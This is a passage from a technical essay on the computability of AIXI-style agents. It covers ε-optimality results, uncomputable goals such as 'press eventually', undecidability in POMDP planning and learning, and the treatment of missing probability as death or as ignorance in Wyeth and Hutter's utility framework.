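The real AIXI avoids this problem because it is incomputable. No program can compute AIXI's policy to check when an agent departs from it, so no hypothesis in the mixture corresponds to μ. But for every computable agent, there is an environment that gives reward only for departing from that agent's policy.

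The proof doesn't rule out computable agents that come close to AIXI. It shows that departing from π is better by some amount, but this amount may be much smaller than any ε a designer would care about.

### A halting problem for near-optimal agents

To show that near-optimal agents can also be incomputable, Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that contains a much larger temptation. They start with the ordinary mixture, ξ, and define an environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent has seen a certain pattern of observations. The pattern is a run of 1s followed by a 0, and the length of the run encodes a program P. The agent then has a choice:

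- The safe action pays 1/2 at every later step.
- The risky action pays 1 at every later step if P halts. If P runs forever, the environment never responds again.

This is a legitimate hypothesis for AIXI because a program can approach its probabilities from below. The program keeps the probability of the high rewards at zero while it runs P, and raises that probability if P halts.

Leike and Hutter then form a new mixture that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and the old ξ a weight of 1/8. The new mixture contains every hypothesis in ξ, so it is also universal, and some universal machine generates it. Until the agent reaches the choice, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so experience does not change their relative weights.

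If P halts, the risky action is better by 1/2 in ν, which adds at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to its lead. The agent does not know the value of either action in ξ, but both values lie between 0 and 1, so ξ can reduce the lead by at most 1/8. The risky action is still ahead by at least 1/8. If P runs forever, the safe action is ahead by at least 1/8 by the same arithmetic.

Choosing the wrong action lowers the agent's value by 1/8, so an agent whose value is always within 1/9 of the best must take the risky action if P halts and the safe action if P runs forever. Anyone who could compute its policy could therefore solve the halting problem. With these weights, no computable agent is within 1/9 of AIXI's value at every history.

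A limit computable agent can make this choice. Its program outputs the safe action, runs P, and changes its answer to the risky action if P halts, so the answer changes at most once.

With the iterative value, even this is impossible. Leike and Hutter change the environment so that the risky action gives reward 1 at each step only as long as P keeps passing tests in an endless series, for example by printing one more symbol each time. The iterative value counts these rewards only if P passes every test. An agent within 1/9 of the best iterative value must therefore determine whether P prints forever, and no program can make guesses that converge to the right answer for every P. With the recursive value, the rewards received before P stopped would still count.

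Both results depend on the large weight the construction gives ν. If ν's weight were a millionth, the loss from choosing the wrong action would usually be far less than 1/9, and the argument would fail. Leike and Hutter say they proved these bounds only for one specially chosen universal machine, and leave open whether similar bounds hold for every machine.

### Where each agent stands

The table gives the levels for agents with an infinite future and discounted rewards. Each entry gives the best known upper bound, followed by any lower bound. The entries for AIMU, the agent that knows its environment, also assume a computable discount. The two definitions of value agree for AIMU because its environment never ends.

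| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | Delta-3. Not computable on any universal machine; on some, it solves the halting problem | Limit computable. On some machines, it solves the halting problem |
| AIXI, iterative value | Delta-4. Not computable on any universal machine; on some, it answers every Pi-2 question | Delta-3. On some machines, it answers every Pi-2 question |

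The journal paper's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems prove this only for the iterative version, on a specially chosen machine. For exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value, the theorems leave the question open. The lower bound does not rule out a limit computable agent, since such an agent could solve the halting problem in the limit, and the upper bound is one level higher, at Delta-3. The exact level depends on how often AIXI faces exact ties. Leike and Hutter raise this question for the iterative version and point out that the upper bound would drop if ties occurred only finitely often, because a program could have the right answers to a finite list of ties built in.

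The main positive result is that AIXI has limit computable ε-optimal policies under the recursive value. This result covers an infinite future and the ordinary goal of maximising expected reward, and by a corollary in Leike's thesis it holds for any lower semicomputable prior. Agents that seek information over a finite horizon, rather than reward, also have limit computable ε-optimal policies.

Still, limit computability is a weak form of approximation, because there is no bound on how long the program takes to settle on a nearly optimal action. An agent that must act after running the program for an hour at each step might act on a guess that the program would later have changed.

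This matters for Armstrong's third premise, that computable variants approximate AIXI's efficiency. Leike and Hutter's positive result does not give him such an agent, because it provides only guesses that converge. Their negative result shows that, for at least one choice of weights, no computable agent is within 1/9 of AIXI at every history. This standard is demanding because it includes histories the agent may almost never encounter, and a computable agent could still do well in most environments people care about. The premise therefore needs a weaker sense of "approximate", such as AIXItl's superiority over other agents with the same limits on length and time.

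### Corrections and later work

The journal version corrected two errors in the earlier papers. Daniel Filan found a problem in the definition of the class of environments, and Manlio Valenti found one in the proof that places the iterative value at Pi-2. Neither correction changed the levels in the table. Leike's 2016 thesis still contains the older version of the Pi-2 proof. The 2015 paper on AIXI uses the symbols V and W the other way round.

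The results also depend on how one defines an environment. Leike and Hutter require that the probability of a whole sequence of percepts be lower semicomputable. If they had instead required this of the probability of each next percept given the history, their results for a single environment would be the same. But the mixture of all such environments would no longer be lower semicomputable, and the bounds for AIXI depend on that property.

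In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter proved that the value of a policy before the interaction starts is lower semicomputable if the policy is computable and the possible rewards include zero but no negative numbers. The same holds for the best achievable value. Lower semicomputability is stronger than limit computability, but it does not directly improve Leike and Hutter's result for ε-optimal AIXI, which needed only limit computable values. Values usually stop being lower semicomputable once they are updated on what has happened so far, because updating again requires dividing by a probability that a program can only approach from below. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues still named incomputability as the main obstacle to using AIXI and its associated measure of intelligence.

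### When the agent knows its environment

AIMU has the same goal as AIXI but knows its environment, so comparing the two separates the difficulty of the goal from the difficulty of prediction. For any ε > 0, an agent can compute a policy whose expected reward is within ε of AIMU's. The discount factors have a finite sum and no reward exceeds 1, so the agent can calculate a step after which all later discounted rewards total less than ε/2. It then examines every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to that step, calculates the expected reward of each plan precisely enough to stay within ε, and takes the first action of the best plan.

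This takes a finite but potentially very long time. When γ = 0.9, the 44 steps that matter most allow 4^44 sequences, or about 3 × 10²⁶, even with only two actions and two percepts.

Exactly optimal AIMU is only limit computable, again because of ties. A program can calculate the values of two actions to any precision. If the values differ, it will eventually find the difference, but if they are equal, it will keep checking forever. It can assume a tie and revise that if it finds a difference, which is enough for limit computability.

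The goal of discounted reward does not cause AIXI's incomputability. If we replace ξ with a known computable environment and keep the same goal, near-optimal actions become computable, and accepting a small loss removes the problem of ties. The iterative formula adds another difficulty, but that comes from a faulty definition of expected reward, which Leike and Hutter repaired without changing what the agent is rewarded for.

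The agent reads its rewards from its percepts, so it can compute the total for a finite history by adding them up. Bounded rewards and a summable discount limit how much the rest of the future can change that total, so a finite search is enough for planning. Without these properties, planning could be incomputable even for an agent that knew its environment completely.

The requirement that rewards be non-negative matters because adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy if the world may end, though not if it is certain to continue. Suppose an agent can either receive 0.4 at every step forever or take an action that ends the interaction at once. It chooses the 0.4. If we subtract 0.5 from every reward, the first option gives −0.1 at every step while the second still counts as 0, so the agent ends the interaction. Wyeth and Hutter show that negative rewards also break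 lower semicomputability. If we reverse the sign of every reward, a program can generally approach the value only from above. With a computable discount, ε-optimal AIXI should still be limit computable in this case, because the agent can cut off the distant future with a known error and the remaining finite calculation converges.

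## Which simple goals have no computable utility function?

Planning for discounted reward is a finite search because the early part of a history determines nearly all of the total reward. Many goals that fit in a few words lack this property, such as "press the button at some time." A function that gives one score to every history with a press and a lower score to the history without one is incomputable. The proof involves neither a universal prior nor uncertainty about the environment.

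### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

The AI researcher Abram Demski gives the usual definition in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). A utility function is computable if some program takes an infinite history and an allowed error, prints a number within that error of the history's utility, and halts. The program reads the history symbol by symbol, as if from an endless tape. Continuity follows in three steps:

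1. Run the program on a history h with allowed error ε. It halts, so it has read only finitely many symbols, say the first n.
2. Take any other history that begins with the same n symbols. The program reads the same symbols and prints the same number.
3. That number is within ε of the utility of both histories, so the two utilities differ by at most 2ε.

Since ε can be as small as we like, a long enough beginning determines the utility to any precision, which is what continuity means here.

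Let a history be a string of 0s and 1s, where a 1 marks a step at which the agent presses the button. Suppose a program could compute the function that is 1 if a press ever occurs and 0 otherwise. Given the endless string of 0s and an allowed error of 1/4, it must print a number no higher than 1/4 after reading finitely many symbols, say 5,000. It will then print the same number for a history whose first press comes at step 5,001. The correct value for that history is 1, so the program's error is at least 3/4, and no such program can exist.

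If each step has only finitely many possible symbols, then for each allowed error a single number of steps, H, is enough for every history. Suppose there were no such H. Then for every length, the program would have to read past some beginning of that length. Since there are only finitely many first symbols, at least one of them starts arbitrarily long beginnings of this sort. The same holds for the second symbol after that one, then the third, and so on. These choices form an infinite history on which the program never halts, which is impossible because it has to halt on every history.

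*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a program that finds H. For H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs the utility program on every possible beginning of length H, and it moves on to the next H if any run needs a symbol past the end.

A single bound H is guaranteed only if the alphabet is finite. If the first percept could be any whole number n, the goal "press within n steps" would be computable, but no single H would cover every n.

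A yes-or-no goal gives a history a score of 1 if the history meets it and 0 if not. With an allowed error of 1/3, two histories that agree for the first H steps have scores at most 2/3 apart, so their scores are equal. Such a goal is therefore computable only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a history meets it.

A continuous utility function can still be uncomputable. For example, if all programs are numbered, a utility function can assign 2^(−n) to a press at step n if program n halts and nothing otherwise. Presses after step 20 add less than a millionth in total, so the function is continuous. But computing it would solve the halting problem, because a history with a single press at step n has positive utility exactly when program n halts.

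### Sorting some simple goals

The table sorts six goals about the button. The third column lists the final scores still possible after 100 steps without a press.

| Goal | Score of a history | Scores still possible | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press within 100 steps | 1 if a press occurs in time, otherwise 0 | 0 | Computable |
| Discounted number of presses | Sum of 0.9ᵗ over the steps t with a press | 0 to 0.00024 | Computable |
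| Press at some time | 1 if any press occurs, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | Lower semicomputable |
| Never press | 1 if no press occurs, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | Upper semicomputable |
| Press infinitely often | 1 if the presses never stop, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | Pi-2 |
| Highest long-run average | Fraction of steps with a press, in the limit | Anything from 0 to 1 | Sigma-2 |

A program that scores "press within 100 steps" needs to read at most 100 symbols. Replacing 100 with a trillion would make the program slower, but the score would still be computable. For the discounted number of presses, the steps after the first H can add at most 9 × 0.9^H, so reading 65 symbols is enough to keep the error below 0.01.

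For "press at some time", a program can print 0 and change it to 1 at the first press. For "never press", a program can print 1 and change it to 0 at the first press, so this goal is upper semicomputable. The rule-following goal in Armstrong's draft is also upper semicomputable if someone can check each decision when the agent makes it.

For the last two goals, no program's guesses converge to the right score on every history, even if the guesses may go up and down. Suppose some program's guesses did converge in this way for "press infinitely often". We could then build a history by writing 0s until the guess falls below 1/3, then 1s until it rises above 2/3, and repeating this forever. Each stage ends, because a history that ends in endless 0s scores 0 and one that ends in endless 1s scores 1. The guesses on this history fall below 1/3 and rise above 2/3 infinitely often, so they never converge.

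The same history shows that no program can compute the long-run average, because endless 0s give an average of 0 and endless 1s give an average of 1, whatever came before. If the running average never settles, the usual convention is to take the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The long-run average then exceeds 1/2 exactly when there is a step after which the running average always stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin. This condition has the form "there is" followed by "for all", so the goal is Sigma-2.

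### The button that the agent never presses

Demski uses a version of the procrastination paradox to show how such a goal affects an agent. The agent gets a utility of 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program can approach this utility from below by starting at −10 and switching to 10 at the first press.

AIXI and its relatives choose each action by the best future still possible after it. If the agent presses the button today, it gets 10. If it waits, it can still press tomorrow and get 10, so the two actions tie. They tie every day after that for the same reason. An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting therefore never presses the button, and gets −10.

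This can't happen with discounted reward. Leike and Hutter say that how an agent breaks ties is irrelevant, which is true because discounted utility is continuous. If an agent never takes an action that lowers the best achievable value, then after enough steps all the futures still open to it have utilities within ε of one another, so the future it gets is within ε of the best. This holds for every ε, so the agent loses nothing. With the button, the best achievable value is 10 every day, but the resulting history is worth −10, so the agent loses 20 units without ever taking an action that lowers the best achievable value.

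Comparing whole plans helps only if the agent sticks to the one it picks. "Press on day 1" and "press on day 2" are both worth 10, and "never press" is worth −10, so the agent will adopt a plan that includes a press. But if it chooses again each morning, it can pick "press tomorrow" every time and never press. Demski proposes that the agent always assign some probability to never pressing, which makes pressing now the better action however small that probability is.

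The problem can arise without ties. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and opening the wrong one ends the game. Before opening a door, the agent may ask for as many hints as it likes, each of which is right nine times out of ten. When one door leads by three hints, opening it wins with probability 99.86 per cent, and asking for more hints first can bring that probability as close to 100 per cent as the agent wants. The best value achievable by asking for another hint is therefore always strictly higher than the value of opening a door, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest achievable value never opens one. No best policy exists, although opening the leading door once it is three hints ahead is an excellent policy.

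Opinions differ on whether such goals should be allowed. Demski notes that someone who wants every utility function to be computable could welcome the result, since that requirement rules out the paradox. Demski prefers to keep the goal and drop the requirement. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI theorist, argued in a review of Demski's essay that we may not need uncomputable utility functions, and that researchers should first understand the computable ones thoroughly.

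People often state goals of this kind. Linear temporal logic, a notation that computer scientists first used to specify how systems should behave, has operators for "always" and "eventually". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that it expresses standard control tasks briefly. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a car out of a valley is "eventually at the goal", and swinging up a pendulum is "eventually always up". None of these goals has a computable utility function on infinite histories.

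### Planning when the environment is known

An agent may only need to know which actions make success likely, which might be easier than computing the utility of a complete history. Finding such actions is trivial in some environments, as when the agent can press the button on day one. But the general problem is unsolvable, even for an agent that has a complete, finite description of its environment.

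The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finitely many hidden states, actions and observations, and a table that gives the probability of each next state and observation for every state and action. The agent knows the table but sees only the observations, so it must act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. A robot with noisy sensors is a typical case. The set-up contains no universal mixture and nothing incomputable.

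In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that no program can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. The result holds when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and acts either forever or for a time with no limit fixed in advance. It covers total reward with or without discounting, average reward, and the goal of avoiding certain states.

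For discounted reward, as for AIMU, this difficulty affects only exact comparisons, and a program can still approximate the best value to any desired precision. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation, but only for undiscounted goals.

When the goal is to eventually reach some target state, no program can approximate the best probability of success for every POMDP. No program can even always distinguish POMDPs in which this probability exceeds 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a 1989 paper by Condon and Lipton. But if the agent can see the state, a program can compute the best probability exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the table.

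*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) gives a proof of this type that connects the target to the halting problem. For any simple machine C, the proof constructs an environment in which the agent observes nothing useful and each action writes one letter. The letters are supposed to spell out a record of C's run from start to halt. The environment has a fixed number of states, so it can't store the record, but it can use hidden coin flips to test whether each stage follows from the one before. One pass provides only weak evidence, so the environment uses many passes.

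If C halts, a true record exists, and by writing it enough times the agent can raise its chance of reaching the target above a threshold b. If C never halts, every record contains an error, and nothing the agent writes reaches the target with probability above a smaller number a. Telling the two cases apart would solve the halting problem. A program can still approach the best probability from below by trying ever longer plans. But if C halts after a trillion steps, a plan that raises the probability above b is at least that long, and the estimate stays low until the program finds one.

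These theorems concern methods that work for every POMDP. For any single POMDP, the best probability is a number that some program prints. A universal agent needs a general method because it has to act well in whatever environment it meets. An agent that knows its environment can compute nearly optimal actions for discounted reward but not, in general, for "eventually reach the target" in the same environment.

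This is a limit on tractability in Yudkowsky's sense. A person whom rich aliens paid to reach the target would have the same trouble as an agent that wanted to reach it, so the result does not refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. It does show that no program, even with unlimited computing time, can plan nearly optimally for every goal that is easy to state.

"Always" and "eventually" goals differ in what a program can compute about them, though they are mirror images in the table of goals. Fijalkow and colleagues report that, in every POMDP, a program can approximate the best probability of avoiding bad states forever. *Revelations* (2024) explains part of the difference. In a POMDP with n states where no policy is certain to avoid the bad states, every policy has at least some fixed positive probability of entering one within 2ⁿ − 1 steps. The best probability of staying safe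 is then strictly below 1, so whenever it equals 1, some policy achieves it. For a goal of reaching a target, the best probability can be 1 without any policy achieving it, as the two-door example shows. No program can decide in general whether the best probability of reaching a target is 1, though a program can decide whether some policy reaches it with certainty.

The goals at the bottom of the table are no easier:

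- **Finitely many visits.** *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes that for the goal of visiting certain states only finitely often, even the question of whether some policy succeeds with certainty is undecidable.
- **Long-run average.** Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, note that no program can compute or approximate the best long-run average reward for every POMDP.

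The second case shows how close a tractable goal can be to an intractable one. The best long-run average is the limit of the best discounted values as the agent becomes more patient. A program can approximate each discounted value, but no program can determine in general how patient the agent must be for that value to be close to the limit.

Extra information can restore computability. Asadi and colleagues study POMDPs in which the agent has some chance of seeing the true state at every step. A program can approximate the best long-run average in these POMDPs. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and no method can avoid that growth in general. Fijalkow and colleagues give a triply exponential-time algorithm for reaching a target when the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. They don't know whether a faster one exists.

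### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

In the planning problems, the agent knows the probabilities but can't see the state. Learning theory usually studies an agent that can see which of finitely many states it is in, but doesn't know how likely each action is to lead to each state. The agent can experiment and return to the start whenever it likes.

A learning method has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for a goal if, for any shortfall ε and failure rate δ set in advance, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ in every finite environment. Yang and colleagues (2021) require the number of experiments to be at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This limit must not depend on the environment's probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

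They prove that a method with such a guarantee exists for a goal in linear temporal logic if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether a history meets the goal. By the earlier argument about yes-or-no goals, these are exactly the temporal-logic goals with a computable utility function.

The proof that other goals fail uses a pair of environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to a good state with probability p, and the second leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The agent can't leave the good or bad state once it gets there. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The goal is to reach the good state eventually, and the best policy in either environment succeeds with certainty.

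Until the agent has seen an exit from g, it can't tell the environments apart, so however it chooses a policy, the choice fails in at least one of them with probability at least 1/2. The probability of seeing no exit in N experiments is at least (1 − p)^N, so the agent needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) experiments to keep the failure rate below δ. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 when p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of experiments fixed in advance is enough. The result holds even if the agent can experiment from any state it chooses.

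Yang and colleagues adapt the pair of environments to every temporal-logic goal that can't be settled in a fixed number of steps. For each such goal, there is either a history that could keep meeting the goal forever but could also break it arbitrarily late, or one that could keep failing the goal forever but could also come to meet it arbitrarily late. "Always avoid the bad state" fails for the first reason, in the same two environments. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms, which needed more and more samples as p shrank from 0.1 to 0.001.

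The theorem is a worst-case result. An agent with a prior over p, such as a universal agent, can still do well on average because it considers some values of p more likely than others, but it has no guarantee that covers every environment.

Yang and colleagues (2023) prove a positive result for goals in general, including ones that temporal logic can't express. It covers goals with bounded scores in finite environments whose states the agent can see. If the utility function is continuous, the number of experiments the agent needs has an upper bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. This bound assumes that the agent can look up the exact score of any infinite history. If the utility function is computable, the assumption is unnecessary, and the computing time has a bound of the same kind.

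Their method finds a number of steps, H, that is enough to determine the score to within ε/2, and treats every possible history of up to H steps as a separate state. The agent receives its whole reward at step H, which turns the goal into a task of fixed length that existing algorithms can learn. The number of new states can be enormous, since an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about 100 million histories of just 5 steps. This theorem, unlike the one from 2021, doesn't require the number of experiments to be polynomial.

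Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a goal that assigns 0 to the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. This goal isn't continuous, because a history can match the sequence for any length of time and then depart from it. But in a finite environment, a policy without memory has zero probability of producing the sequence forever, so every such policy scores 1 and there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no goal in the literature with this pattern.

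A designer can also replace a goal with a continuous one that resembles it. In a variant of temporal logic by Littman and others, "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at each step. Yang and colleagues prove that every goal in this variant is computable. If the expiry probability is 1 per cent, pressing the button today is worth 1 and pressing tomorrow is worth 0.99, so the agent presses at once.

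However, the replacement is a different goal. The agent prefers a 60 per cent chance of success now to certain success in 100 steps, because it values the latter at only about 0.37. An expiry probability of 0.1 per cent corrects this choice, but the agent makes the same mistake when the certain success is 1,000 steps away. In a known environment, one can often choose an expiry probability that is small enough. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) shows that a discounted reward can approximate the goal of avoiding bad states arbitrarily closely, but can never represent it exactly.

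*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, when the environment is unknown, no general translation from "eventually reach the target" to discounted reward preserves even near-optimal policies. The paper therefore keeps the original goal and weakens the guarantee. Learning with a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee is possible if the agent knows a lower limit on the environment's non-zero probabilities, so the paper's algorithm guesses one. At stage k it assumes that no non-zero probability is below 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the allowed shortfall and the allowed failure rate to 1/2ᵏ.

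If the smallest probability is one in a thousand, the guess is correct from stage 10 onwards. Only finitely many policies need no memory, so there is a gap between the best of them and the next best. The allowed shortfall eventually becomes smaller than this gap, and any of these policies within the shortfall is then optimal. The failure rates have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal. The algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown probabilities.

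## Which utility functions can replace AIXI's reward?

A utility function can replace AIXI's reward only if every policy has an expected utility and some policy has the highest one. Early proposals for such agents did not settle which functions meet these conditions. Laurent Orseau introduced the "utility agent" in 2011. *AIXIjs* (2017), the write-up of a software demonstration of universal agents, describes it as a reinforcement learner that replaces the reward with a bounded function of the history at each step and maximises the discounted sum of its values. Bill Hibbard and Alex Mennen each proposed other versions in 2012.

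Wyeth and Hutter say that Orseau hinted at a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously. Their utility function, u, scores a whole history at once, and their definition covers the earlier proposals. For infinite histories, this adds less generality than one might expect. If u is continuous, the undecided part of its value shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer. A designer can therefore split u into rewards given over time, each covering the value secured since the last one. With suitable discount factors, these rewards add up to one of Orseau's discounted sums. Wyeth and Hutter make a bigger change in how they treat histories that end.

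### Death or ignorance

Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than one. Discounted reward needs no separate rule for the missing probability, because its value formula adds up only the rewards that arrive. A general utility function u needs such a rule. Take the machine from earlier that prints 1 if a coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, runs a program P and prints 0 only once P has halted. Suppose u is 1 for the output 1 and 0.3 for the output 0. If P halts, the expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.65. If P never halts, the machine prints nothing after tails, and the designer has to choose a utility for that half of the probability.

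One option is to interpret missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends and the agent dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) support this reading in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, missing probability has exactly the same effect as a chance of entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. With a general u, the designer must assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the average utilities are then well defined, because the probabilities of the beginnings of histories determine a unique proper distribution over finite and infinite histories. In this distribution, the probability of a finite history is the amount that goes missing right after it.

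Under the death reading, an agent's behaviour depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In an earlier example, subtracting 0.5 from every reward made an agent end an interaction it would otherwise have continued. Martin and colleagues prove a general result for AIMU, the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, AIMU never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

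They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true danger. Each new percept lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the interaction would end. But the estimate can stay high for actions AIXI never takes. The meaning of missing probability should therefore matter most early in an interaction and for untried actions.

The other option is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the destruction of the agent's hardware, and a program could also predict that destruction by printing blank percepts forever. On this reading, the history continues, but the agent has no probabilities for how it continues. Its beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions, called a credal set in the theory of imprecise probability. The set contains every distribution that gives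 each event at least as much probability as the agent's mixture does. If P never halts in the coin example, these are the distributions in which the output is 1 with probability at least one half, and the expected utility could be anything from 0.65 to 1.

The agent needs a single number to compare policies. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

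∮ u dν = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ν(u ≥ b) db

where b runs over all levels of utility and ν(u ≥ b) is the probability of reaching level b for certain. A history that stops counts towards level b only if every possible continuation would reach b. In the coin example, every output reaches all levels up to 0.3, which contributes 0.3. Only the output 1 reaches the levels from 0.3 to 1, and it has probability one half, which contributes 0.35. The total is 0.65, the lowest expected utility in the set. This is no accident, because under mild conditions the Choquet integral always equals the minimum over the credal set. An agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

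### A perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the death reading with an environment they call "perilous". The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Each time the agent takes action 2, the environment ends with probability one half before giving that reward. The discount at step t is 2^(−t).

Always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes action 2, the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^(−t), and the discount is also 2^(−t), so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. An agent that treats missing probability as death therefore takes action 1.

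On the ignorance reading, the history continues after the program stops, and in the worst case every later reward is the lowest possible one. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, every history is worth at least 1 in total. For the policy that always takes action 2, a first reward of 2 raises the guaranteed total by 1/2 and arrives with probability 1/2. A second raises it by 1/4 and arrives with probability 1/4, and so on. The policy's value is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, so this agent takes action 2.

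| Meaning of missing probability | Possible rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, after subtracting 1 from every reward | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance | 1, 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, after subtracting 1 from every reward | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, with a reward of 0 that is never paid | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the agent's preference under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading the preference stays the same, because the worst case falls by as much as everything else. But if 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation under the ignorance reading gives a reward of 0 forever, and the agent goes back to preferring action 1, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

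Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same values for discounted reward if the possible rewards include 0 and no negative numbers. The standard value of AIXI, which counts rewards until the interaction ends, is then also a worst-case value over a credal set. They call the agreement almost a coincidence, because it depends on 0 being both the reward after death and the lowest possible reward during life.

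For other goals, the two readings can give the agent completely different preferences. Suppose a history that ends at step t has utility 2^(−t) and one that never ends has utility 0. Under the death reading, the agent tries to end the interaction as soon as possible. Under the ignorance reading, every history continues and has utility 0, so the agent is indifferent between all policies. Wyeth and Hutter note that their most general utilities under the death reading have no equivalent as Choquet integrals.

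### When a best policy exists

A goal can give every policy a value and still leave AIXI without a best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample, the environment gives one reward, the first time the agent takes action 1. If that happens at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, so it is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.999 at step 1,000. Waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, but never taking action 1 gives 0, so no policy is best, as in the game with two doors.

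They therefore require u to be continuous. A best policy then exists, by an argument that runs as follows:

1. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest value that policies can approach.
2. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Keep only those. There are also finitely many first percepts, so infinitely many of the remaining policies agree on what to do after each of them. Keep only those, and continue in the same way.
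3. The shared choices define a limit policy. For any number n, it agrees with infinitely many of the original policies during the first n steps.
4. Since u is continuous, the first n steps determine the utility of every history to within some error, so the value of the limit policy is within that error of the values of the policies it agrees with. The error shrinks to zero as n grows. The limit policy therefore reaches the highest value.

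In the counterexample, the limit policy is "never act", because at any given step nearly all the policies in the improving sequence are still waiting. Its value is 0, while the values of the policies in the sequence approach 1, so step 4 of the argument fails. Multiplying the payment at step t by 0.9ᵗ makes the utility function continuous. Acting is then worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent should act at step 4.

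Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, because the argument works whenever the limit of a sequence of policies is at least as good as the policies in the sequence. The goal "never press the button" meets this condition even though it is not continuous, because if the limit policy presses at step 50, so do infinitely many policies in the sequence. "Press at some time" does not meet it, because policies that press later and later can have a limit that never presses. Similarly, in partially observable environments, the condition holds for avoiding bad states but not for reaching a target.

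Under the death reading, continuity also limits the utilities of finite histories. A long finite history must have almost the same utility as the infinite histories that begin with it, so the utility lost by dying must shrink towards zero the later death comes. A designer therefore can't assign 1 to every history that goes on forever and 0 to every history that ends, because death at step one billion would then reduce utility as much as death at step ten.

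### Values that a program can approach from below

An optimal policy may exist even if no program can compute its value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, then under the ignorance reading the value of any computable policy before the interaction starts is lower semicomputable. The best achievable value is also lower semicomputable. Their result for discounted reward is a special case.

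To see why, let g(x) be the utility that a finite history x guarantees, which is the lowest utility among all its infinite continuations. A program can find lower bounds on g(x) by running the program for u on every continuation up to some length. Once all of them have passed a certain level, g(x) is at least that high. The guarantee never falls as a history gets longer, and the value of a policy is

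g(empty history) + Σ over histories x of ν(x) × (rise in g at the last step of x)

where ν(x) is the probability that the history begins with x. A program can approach each probability from below, and any probability that it has not yet found counts as the worst case. Finding more probability can only raise the total, so the program can report the highest total confirmed so far. An optimistic agent, which assumed the best continuation after every stop, would face the opposite problem. It would start with a high estimate and lower it as more probability turned up.

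The argument fails for general utilities under the death reading. The probability that a history ends exactly after x is ν(x) minus the total probability of x's one-step continuations. A program's estimate of this difference can fall as the program finds more probability for the continuations.

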